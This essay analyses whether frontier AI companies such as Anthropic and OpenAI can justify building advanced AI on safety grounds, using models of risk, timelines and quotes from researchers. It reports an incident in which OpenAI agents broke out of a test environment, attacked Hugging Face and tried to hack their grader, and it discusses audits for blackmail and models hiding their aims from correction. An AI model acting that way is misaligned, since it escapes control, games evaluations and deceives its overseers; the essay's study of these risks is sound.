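# Why frontier AI developers' strategies depend on claiming alignment is solvable in time

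## What it means to say that alignment can be solved in time

Several companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems warn that such systems could cause a catastrophe, yet cite safety as one reason to build them. Roughly, they argue that advanced AI is coming anyway and will arrive more safely if careful people are among its builders. Critics respond that this works only if someone can learn to control these systems before they become dangerous. If nobody can, they argue, a careful leading company is helping to cause what it fears. They add that such a company cannot easily tell the public that the problem is too hard, because it would then lose its own reason for continuing.

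Whether the critics are right depends partly on facts about AI and partly on which of several quite different claims people mean when they call the problem "solvable".

### The basic terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. In the summer of 2026, for example, alignment failed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that act by themselves over many steps) broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked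 them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), notes in *An Alien Mind* that the agents refrained from tricking people into giving them access, but did other things that went against the spirit of their training. Pachocki sees generalisation as the basic difficulty, because good behaviour in the situations that training covers may not carry over to new ones.

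A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could let an AI system, or a person misusing it, do catastrophic harm. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is the first model the company has rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Capability and misalignment are separate, and the worst outcomes from loss of control require both. Amodei worries about the Hugging Face attack for this reason. It did minimal damage, but he thinks a more skilled swarm with the same disposition could have caused a catastrophe.

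*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In that paper, Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says it has not reached that point. Amodei uses the term for the partial version already under way.

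As of late 2026, the strongest models can carry out research projects and, in Pachocki's words, "are becoming superhuman in their ability to break in and out of computer systems". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

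### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that alignment is going well, or badly, may have any of these in mind:

- Today's models behave well. They mostly do what their developers and users intend, in the situations that anyone has checked.
- Alignment is solvable in principle. Some method exists, found or not, that would make even a very capable system reliable.
- Alignment is solvable in time. People can get such methods working well enough before AI systems become capable of catastrophic harm.
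- Alignment is already solved. The methods now in hand would do for much more capable systems too.

If alignment is already solved, it is solvable in time, and if it is solvable in time, it is solvable in principle. Neither implication holds in reverse. Good behaviour in today's models neither implies any of these claims nor follows from them. A company with sound alignment methods could still release a badly behaved model because it was in a hurry, and a company whose current model behaves well might have no idea how to align the next one.

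Informed people disagree about whether alignment can be solved in time. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks that safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies will not get there without regulation, since they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk levels that society accepts from, say, nuclear reactors. His position implies that alignment is solvable in principle but will not be solved in time on the present course. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, which reports Russell's view, also describes researchers who have grown much less worried. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. That is close to the view that existing methods are enough, though it is hard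 to call alignment solved when the estimated chance of extinction is still at least 5%.

People inside the companies usually hold that alignment is solvable but not yet solved. Leike (2026), a leader of Anthropic's alignment research, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that he has never been more optimistic, but he still calls aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) an unsolved problem. Pachocki believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

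Alignment may not be solvable even in principle. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a range of scenarios. In the most pessimistic, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", so nobody should develop very advanced AI. Anthropic did not claim to know which scenario is true.

### Why well-behaved models leave the question open

Leike's case for optimism draws on the good behaviour of current models. As of January 2026, Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment was automated auditing. Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario to investigate, such as an AI shopping assistant on the dark web or a model facing shutdown unless it harms people. The agent tries to elicit misbehaviour from the model under test, and a separate model judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and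 Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, scored better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about level with Opus 4.5. Failures in which models acting as agents resorted to things like blackmail fell to practically zero after fairly simple changes to the training data.

Leike's team's best guess was that the models' awareness of being tested explained only a small part of the improvement. The team had examined the models' internals and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice that it was under evaluation. So the result is decent evidence that the models of late 2025 behaved better than those of six months before.

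It is much weaker evidence about whether alignment can be solved in time because, as Leike himself says, the work so far has been "on easy mode". Researchers can still understand what the models produce, so they can write training data, check the judge's verdicts and notice when a score is misleading. In 2023, Anthropic compared this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. Once models are more capable than the researchers, nobody can properly check an audit score.

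Hubinger (2025), also writing from inside Anthropic, makes the same case at greater length in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". But the failures researchers have caught so far were easy to catch, because the models wrote out their bad reasoning in plain words. He is most concerned about a threat developers have barely met yet, which would come from heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. In these tasks, acquiring resources and influence helps a model succeed, and the model might learn to hide its aims to keep them from being changed.

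Good audit results are evidence that alignment is solvable in time only to the extent that they would be less likely if it were not. If the hard part begins once humans can no longer check AI systems, we should expect good results up to that point either way. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, writing that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

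In the discussion beneath Hubinger's essay, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, compared the problem to mathematical induction. A well-behaved model today is the first step, and each aligned generation can then help people supervise the next, which is only slightly more capable. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope and gives it a reasonable chance, but he fears that a single misaligned model, put to work on designing its successor, could align that successor to itself. He also argued that the gap between generations is growing, which another participant disputed, citing benchmark indexes that rise in a roughly straight line. If Garriga-Alonso is right, the audits are important evidence for the first step, but the dispute over whether alignment can be solved in time is about the later ones.

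### A comparison of two dates

Whether alignment is solved in time depends on the date when alignment methods become good enough for systems that could do catastrophic harm (*M*, for methods) and the date when such systems exist (*C*, for capability). Alignment is solved in time if *M* comes no later than *C*. Nobody knows either date, so it makes sense to ask how probable that is.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose *C* is equally likely to be 2027, 2029 or 2031, and *M* is equally likely to be 2028, 2030 or 2032, independently of *C*. Methods come first in three of the nine possible pairs, so the chance is one in three. If capability is delayed by two years and methods are not, methods come first in six pairs, and the chance doubles to two in three. If *M* falls in the 2040s, the chance is zero with or without the delay.

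Much of the present disagreement is about how much extra time alignment needs. Amodei believes that spending even "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He and his colleagues do not think that anyone is a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence.

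The two sides may also mean different things by solving alignment. Leike argues that instead of aligning superintelligence directly, humans need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to be left to do it. That would bring *M* a good deal closer. Hubinger supports the plan but warns that aligning the automated researcher might itself require solving some of the hard problems, and that a company in a race might not have time to let it finish. Russell's standard, which society applies to nuclear reactors, would push *M* much further off.

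Developers have sometimes put a figure on *M*. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve alignment for superintelligent systems in four years, by 2027. Leike, then the team's co-leader, explained the plan on the podcast AXRP, in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). For comparison, Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down, and OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither is quite the same as catastrophic capability, but both would bring it nearer. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged, in a post that Kahn quotes, that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

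Frontier developers are unusual in being able to move both dates. They can bring *M* forward through research, and lately by automating that research. In one Anthropic experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two human researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap using about $18,000 of computing, although the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

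They can also push *C* back. This is now called *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own AI research. The effect of such measures may be modest. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. These delays are well short of a year or two because research continues in the meantime with the previous model,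 which is only slightly worse.

The difficulty is that much of what developers do moves both dates at once. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment has been closely intertwined with progress in AI generally. His example is training on human feedback, an alignment technique that was also the key to the first AI assistants. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the risks from them. If so, stopping then would have delayed *M* as well as *C*. Recursive self-improvement makes the difficulty worse, because the same automated researchers can work on either alignment or capability, and alignment won't necessarily gain more from them.

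### Builders who warn

Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, before he co-founded Anthropic, and recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic described its position as "peculiar" because it develops what it believes might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The comments published with it include some from Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, two of OpenAI's co-founders.

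These people have kept building, and say that safety is part of the reason. Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming regardless and that developers focused on safety should be at the frontier when it does. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. Neither position is absurd, but both look far better if alignment is solvable in time. Amodei comes close to saying this when he says that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

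Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, comments on Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks very small: "He has to take this position." One question is whether a company could justify building frontier AI without believing that alignment is solvable in time. People can need a belief and still have good grounds for it, so a second question is whether the need distorts what a company says about the evidence. A third is whether a developer that lost the belief would stop building frontier AI.

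## The argument that a safety rationale requires alignment to be solvable

A *safety rationale* is the justification that a developer lowers the total risk from AI by taking part in frontier AI development. Amodei's version for Anthropic is that the overall risk would be lower if the company operated carefully than if it did not exist. He calls the main mechanism the *race to the top*. Anthropic publishes its safety methods, shows that responsible practices are possible, and attracts recruits and customers who care about them. Competitors then copy the practices to avoid losing out.

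The *dependence argument* is that a safety rationale fails unless alignment is solvable in time, so a developer who relies on one has to claim that it is. Mowshowitz wrote that Amodei "has to take this position", referring to the view that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce AI's risks to acceptable levels. Mowshowitz thinks nothing else could justify the race to the top, because to pursue it Anthropic also races towards superintelligence, and it draws other companies into both races.

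Others had made versions of the argument before. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 forum post, calls it a bad idea to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) without knowing how to control it. The post allows that a lab might have special reasons to do so, and asks labs to publish those reasons and the observations that would make them stop. A 2025 post, *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, is closer to the present argument. It describes Anthropic's leaders as reasonably sincere, but argues that their strategies do not make sense if alignment is hard enough in certain ways. For example, beating China to superintelligence would be worth nothing if the winner lost control of it anyway.

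### The premises

In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. A developer that builds frontier AI adds to the danger. Its own systems might cause a catastrophe, and its competition pushes other developers to go faster.
2. Safety therefore justifies building only if the developer removes more danger than it adds.
3. To remove danger, the developer has to make powerful AI systems less likely to cause a catastrophe, either its own systems or those of companies that copy its methods.
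4. If alignment is not solvable in time, nobody's methods will do much to achieve this, and a careful developer's systems will be about as dangerous as anyone else's.
5. So if alignment is not solvable in time, building adds danger and removes almost none.

A developer that justifies itself by safety must therefore claim that alignment is solvable in time. Withdrawing the claim would remove the organisation's stated reason to exist or continue.

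Amodei at least partly accepts the first premise. He writes that the race to the top works better for a leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In 2023, Anthropic advised that nobody should develop very advanced AI in the most pessimistic scenario, which is close to the fifth premise. The third premise is easier to dispute, since a developer might also reduce danger by warning governments or helping to slow everyone down.

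Nobody knows whether alignment is solvable, but the fourth premise treats its solvability as a settled fact. A developer has to decide under uncertainty, and it is not obvious how likely success must be before building makes sense.

### Logical, institutional and psychological dependence

A company can depend on a claim in more than one way. The dependence is *logical* if the company's justification fails without the claim. It is *institutional* if staff, investors, customers or regulators would withdraw their support if the company gave up the claim. It is *psychological* if people need to believe the claim to carry on with their work.

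It is easy to imagine that AI developers depend on claiming alignment is solvable, but harder to show that they do. *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment* expresses doubt that society would let a company deploy a system with, for example, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. In the discussion of the 2023 post, one commenter predicted that if OpenAI announced a figure like that while Meta kept dismissing the risk, OpenAI would lose a lot of business and might attract regulators. Another replied that Amodei had already publicly given a figure of around 25%, without any visible significant losses. A commenter on the 2025 post pointed instead to Anthropic's staff, who hold shares in the company even when their job is to evaluate its risks, and wrote that a pause of months or years "could be a death sentence for the company".

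In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped to found modern AI, describes his own psychological dependence on reassuring beliefs. He recalls playing down colleagues' warnings for years and "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a fix in time.

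These kinds of dependence can occur separately. A developer that exists purely to make money has no safety rationale to lose, but its investors might still withdraw if it admitted that nobody could control its product. An employee with no shares and no attachment to the work could still see that the company's justification requires alignment to be solvable. Testing for logical dependence takes simple arithmetic and no knowledge of anyone's motives.

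### A simple model

Suppose that a developer cares only about preventing a catastrophe and is deciding whether to build frontier AI. Three probabilities matter:

- *q* is the chance that others build dangerous AI if the developer abstains.
- *r0* is the risk of catastrophe if others build it without the developer.
- *r1* is the risk of catastrophe if the developer takes part, in which case somebody certainly builds it.

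If nobody builds dangerous AI, it cannot cause a catastrophe, so abstaining leaves a risk of *q* × *r0*. Taking part leaves a risk of *r1*. Safety alone supports taking part only if *r1* is less than *q* × *r0*.

Put another way, the developer must cut the risk by a fraction larger than 1 − *q*, the chance that nobody would build dangerous AI if the developer stayed out. If *q* is 0.95, it must cut the risk by more than 5%.

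The numbers below are invented for illustration, with *q* set at 0.95. The last column gives the value *q* would have to exceed for safety to support taking part.

| How hard alignment is | *r0* | *r1* | Risk if the developer abstains | Does safety support taking part? | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly hopeless | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.9025 | No | 0.989 |
| Nearly trivial | 0.010 | 0.0098 | 0.0095 | No | 0.98 |
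| Intermediate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.285 | Yes | 0.667 |

When alignment is nearly hopeless, the careful developer cuts the risk by about 1%, which does not make up for the 5% chance that staying out would have removed the risk entirely. Critics usually have this case in mind.

The safety rationale also fails if alignment is nearly trivial, because a careful developer can again do little to reduce the risk. If even careless companies will avoid catastrophe 99 times in 100, a careful one can lower the risk by at most one percentage point. The developer might have other excellent reasons to build, such as curing diseases or making money, but it could not say that the world needs it for safety.

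The developer's care makes a large difference only in the intermediate case, where it lowers the risk from 28.5% to 20%. A safety rationale therefore needs alignment to be hard enough that a developer's care matters and easy enough that this care can succeed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the same middle ground without the algebra. He argues that Anthropic is "great" if the problems are difficult but solvable with its approaches, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty from Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, which runs from "trivial" through engineering feats like the steam engine and the Apollo programme to "impossible". A safety rationale is strongest if alignment is roughly as hard as those engineering feats.

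Amodei's account of why he went into the field fits this too. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and holds that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build it. In the model, a fixed probability means that *r1* equals *r0*, so taking part can never lower the risk, whatever the value of *q*. Amodei therefore has to reject a fixed probability, but it is less clear that he also has to claim, as he does, that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

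### How much confidence a developer needs

The intermediate case passes despite a 20% chance of catastrophe. The model doesn't require the developer to expect success, or even to consider the remaining risk tolerable. It therefore supports only the weak version of the dependence argument.

Under the strong version, a developer must claim that people will very probably solve alignment in time, so that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the weak version, the developer need only claim that there is some chance of this, and that its taking part raises the chance enough to outweigh the harm.

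Some people openly reason in the weak way. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains his move in late 2025 from a large grantmaker to the company. He lists the downsides of Anthropic's existence, including a fiercer race, earlier arrival of powerful AI and a contribution to deploying it riskily. But he feels worse when he imagines the AI landscape without Anthropic than with it. Without promising that alignment will work out, he concludes that the company is net positive in expectation, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He also says he is substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there.

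The 2025 post's author sees at least a 60% chance that aligning superintelligence is really hard, but argues that a much lower chance would be enough to condemn Anthropic's approach. The author says even a 15% chance that alignment needs a pause of 10 to 30 years would make it "pretty crazy" to race as Anthropic does. In the exchange about the post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic agreed that 15% would be a crux, but put the chance at about 5%, and later at 2–5%.

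Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also put the chance at about 5%, did not see why strategy should depend on that estimate. Raising it to 15% or even 50% would hardly change his own strategy if his other views stayed the same. Greenblatt guessed, with very low confidence, that replacing a token safety effort with a well-executed one-year pause would reduce the risk from around 40% to 20%. Since a one-year pause is much easier to get than a twenty-year one, he would rather work toward it than hold out for a risk below 5%. The post's author conceded that the original reasoning was not very persuasive as stated. The concession seems right, because a developer can think it quite likely that alignment needs decades and still do the most good by preparing for the cases where it does not.

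As *q* approaches 1, the weak version becomes very easy to satisfy. At 0.99, abstaining in the nearly hopeless case leaves a risk of 0.9405, just above 0.94, so the rationale passes. A developer could put the probability of catastrophe at 94% and still truthfully say that it was building for the sake of safety. Even some severe critics of the companies accept similar reasoning. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, but Lifland writes that if negotiations failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless, development should resume, as slowly as possible without losing to China.

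Other critics find this far too permissive. If Anthropic's existence is good as long as it improves a little on the competition, however much harm it does, then continuing to scale is "extremely easy to justify," as one commenter on the 2025 post wrote. Governments can reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of falling behind a rival could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

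All developers can also apply the test at the same time. Bengio observes that each American company believes it must get there first because only it will deploy the technology morally. If three companies each think they are a little safer than the other two, each can cite the others' plans to justify a high *q*, and all three build. Each may have calculated correctly, given what the others are doing, but the world might still be much safer if they all stopped together.

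A critic needs another premise, possibly a moral one, to get from the weak version of the argument to the strong one. Bengio says that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. On that view, a developer may not impose a 20% risk on everyone just because others would have imposed 30%.

Alternatively, the critic could argue that the developer has a better option than the two in the model, building and abstaining. It could refuse to build and also push for a general slowdown. If that lowered *q* from 0.95 to 0.6, the risk in the intermediate case would be 18%, compared with 20% for taking part. According to the 2025 post, Anthropic should tell people that a pause of more than a decade may be necessary. Greenblatt doubts that any strategy open to Anthropic would raise the chance of such a long pause enough to be worthwhile.

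A safety rationale commits Amodei only to the view that Anthropic lowers the risk, and he could hold that view while thinking the remaining risk dreadful. The claim that "he has to take this position" is therefore too strong logically. But he has committed himself to more by promising that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that building AI safely was possible. A developer committed only to lowering the risk could lose that belief and carry on, provided it still made a catastrophe slightly less likely.

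### When taking part moves both dates

Much of the difference between *r0* and *r1* depends on timing. A frontier developer's alignment research may bring forward the date when alignment methods are good enough (*M*), and its products and the competition they provoke may bring forward the date of catastrophic capability (*C*). Roughly, taking part helps only if it brings *M* forward by more than it brings *C* forward.

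In the earlier example with invented dates, alignment methods have a one in three chance of arriving before capability. A developer that brings only methods forward by two years raises that chance to two in three. If it brings both forward by two years, the faster capability cancels the gain from its alignment research and the chance stays at one in three. If it brings only capability forward, the chance falls to one in nine.

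Which of these is most realistic depends partly on what alignment research requires. The 2025 post discusses Nate Soares's argument that some research is *serial*, meaning that a few people have to think deeply for a long time, historically for decades. More researchers or better models to experiment on would not speed it up much. If alignment is like that, a frontier developer can do little about *M* while it pulls *C* closer. Amodei thinks almost the opposite, and calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well.

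An economic model by Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes the trade-off more precise. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *speed*] × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *F* is the level of capability and *speed* is the rate at which it rises. The term *h* is the danger of using systems at that level, and *k* is the danger of each further increase in capability, when developers train a model whose properties nobody yet knows. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been.

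Slowing down lets developers learn more about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes the world to systems at that level for longer. If safety research produced no new knowledge, delay could add months of exposure without improving safety.

Under Gan's main assumptions, three competing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power they put into capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. Where each new lab brings its own hazard, adding labs raises the total risk in the cases Gan calculates. That counts against a developer that enters the race for safety's sake. However, the model holds every lab's safety effort fixed, so it leaves out the main contribution such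 a developer hopes to make.

One of Gan's variations is closer to a successful race to the top. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. A developer whose example brought this about, without speeding anyone up, would pass the simple test whenever *q* exceeded about 0.71. It would easily satisfy the weak version, even though catastrophe would still be more likely than not.

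These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose the productivity of safety research to match another figure in the same example. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Without that measurement, neither a developer nor its critics can calculate whether the developer's work brings *M* forward by more than *C*.

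## Anthropic's stated reasons for building frontier AI

Anthropic first explained its strategy at length in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), without claiming that alignment was solvable in time. It wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It thought that making such systems safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and it wanted a research programme that would be of some use in either case.

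By November 2026, Amodei was writing that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that the industry should slow down to do so. By then, Anthropic had gone from holding back its first model to leading the field.

### Three scenarios and a plan for each

Anthropic divided the range of difficulty into three.

In the *optimistic* scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Another is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's own method, in which a model helps to train itself by judging answers against written principles. Catastrophic accidents are unlikely whatever Anthropic does, and the main dangers include misuse, automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic expected that it might turn to helping policymakers with these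 dangers.

In the *intermediate* scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic's main job would be to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. At the easier end, it hoped to make progress by refining methods like Constitutional AI. At the harder end, its best bet was mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of a neural network's computations into a form humans can follow.

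In the *pessimistic* scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than humans, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then gather as much evidence of this as possible and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the situation were slightly less bad, everyone might need to halt AI progress while safety research caught up.

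This last plan partly answers the dependence argument, because it could let a developer lower the risk even if alignment is unsolvable. The failure of the developer's methods would be convincing evidence that persuades others to stop. The developer would still need to notice that alignment is unsolvable, prove it, and convince governments and competitors, all before anyone builds the systems in question. Anthropic knew this would be difficult. It warned that the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot", and concluded that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

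### Why the research needs frontier models

Anthropic called the need for safety research on frontier systems a major reason for its existence. It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, work only on large models. It also argued that researchers need to see how both the methods and the problems change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce compelling evidence of the danger. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to examine a model's internals and retrain it.

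These reasons support being close to the frontier, but not obviously being ahead of everyone else, since a safety researcher could learn most of the same things from a model slightly behind the best. Anthropic said that research motivated by safety might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier".

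### The objection that scaling suits only the optimistic scenario

In a forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter objected that training ever larger models is fine if alignment comes almost by default and deception by models is easy to see, but very dangerous if alignment is nearly impossible or deception appears abruptly. The commenter thought Anthropic's own argument made matters worse, because the company wanted larger models partly in order to be surprised by them. A slight increase in size had, for instance, taken models from almost never getting three-digit addition right to about 80% accuracy. The commenter argued that a prudent developer that expected more such jumps would stop scaling and work out how abilities had emerged between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. The commenter also suspected that taking every scenario seriously gave Anthropic enough "wiggle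 room" to conclude that scaling was good whatever anyone said.

An Anthropic employee had already answered some of this in the same discussion. The company had no official probabilities, but its staff's views averaged out to roughly equal odds for each scenario. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against it. Anthropic was still investing more in the relatively optimistic scenarios, because there it could most easily raise the chance of a good outcome, for example from 20% to 30%.

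The employee also argued that this work would help if alignment proved harder than hoped. In many pessimistic scenarios, easy safety techniques appear to work and then fail, and researchers cannot study that failure until they have those techniques. Models might also try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give some warning.

The uniform prior matters to the dependence argument. If alignment is equally likely to be nearly hopeless, intermediate or nearly trivial, the invented figures used earlier give an average risk of 39.9% if the developer abstains and 38.3% if it takes part. The benefit in the intermediate case outweighs the harm in the hopeless one, so a developer could build for safety's sake while admitting it has no idea whether alignment is solvable. But the margin is only 1.6 percentage points. If the chance that others would build dangerous AI anyway were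 90% instead of 95%, the risk from abstaining would fall to 37.8%, and the developer should stay out.

The employee's reply is weaker on how anyone would tell the scenarios apart, since the best and the worst may look alike. Anthropic thought this would be nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult with interpretability". The plan to sound the alarm therefore relied on interpretability research, which the company called a big, risky bet.

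### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei's later account emphasizes other companies more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that the race to the top relies on something like market forces and does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

When Anthropic adopts a practice, such as a safeguard against misuse, and still succeeds commercially, it shows that the practice is affordable. Publishing the technical work lets competitors copy the practice cheaply.

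Recruitment gives other AI companies a reason to adopt Anthropic's responsible practices. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of "some responsible or positive practice X". He asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure.

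The last step is regulation, which can reach companies that feel no such pressure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic had at first asked for so little of it. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have imposed useless work and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic had seen this with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that mattered very little could take up nearly all the compliance effort. The company therefore backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers more transparent about safety, which could provide evidence for stricter rules later. By June he thought it was time to regulate frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block unsafe models.

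One recent episode fits the pattern. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with roughly an employee's access who check whether a company follows its own safety practices. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary industry commitments, then advocated similar steps, although the government may have had its own reasons.

Most of the evidence for the recruitment effect is Amodei's own experience. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic need to seem a good cultural fit, so they may praise X and give other companies a false impression of how much it matters. (A false impression would presumably spread X just as well.) In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

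In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 document, Matuschak questioned why, under the original strategy, other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work at all. The race to the top addresses that complaint. Matuschak also objected that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that Anthropic had not explained how it would resist them. The race to the top does less to address this objection, because recruits and customers who reward responsible practices also reward having the best model.

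This kind of competition is also limited in what it can spread. A job candidate can see whether a company publishes risk reports or lets in outside evaluators, but can't see whether its training methods would control a system much smarter than people. If those methods wouldn't work, copying them achieves little. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks the race to the top doesn't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence. The justification is stronger for practices like outside evaluation, which could help people discover that alignment was failing.

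Amodei sees "a real tension" between the extra influence from leading and the acceleration that leading causes. He adds in a note that the race to the top still works for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully. The safety case for leading therefore depends on the benefit of the extra influence outweighing the harm of the extra acceleration. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

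### From near the frontier to the front

Anthropic's early policy was more cautious. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only when, in Anthropic's words, "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. In 2023 Anthropic generally did not publish its capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up progress.

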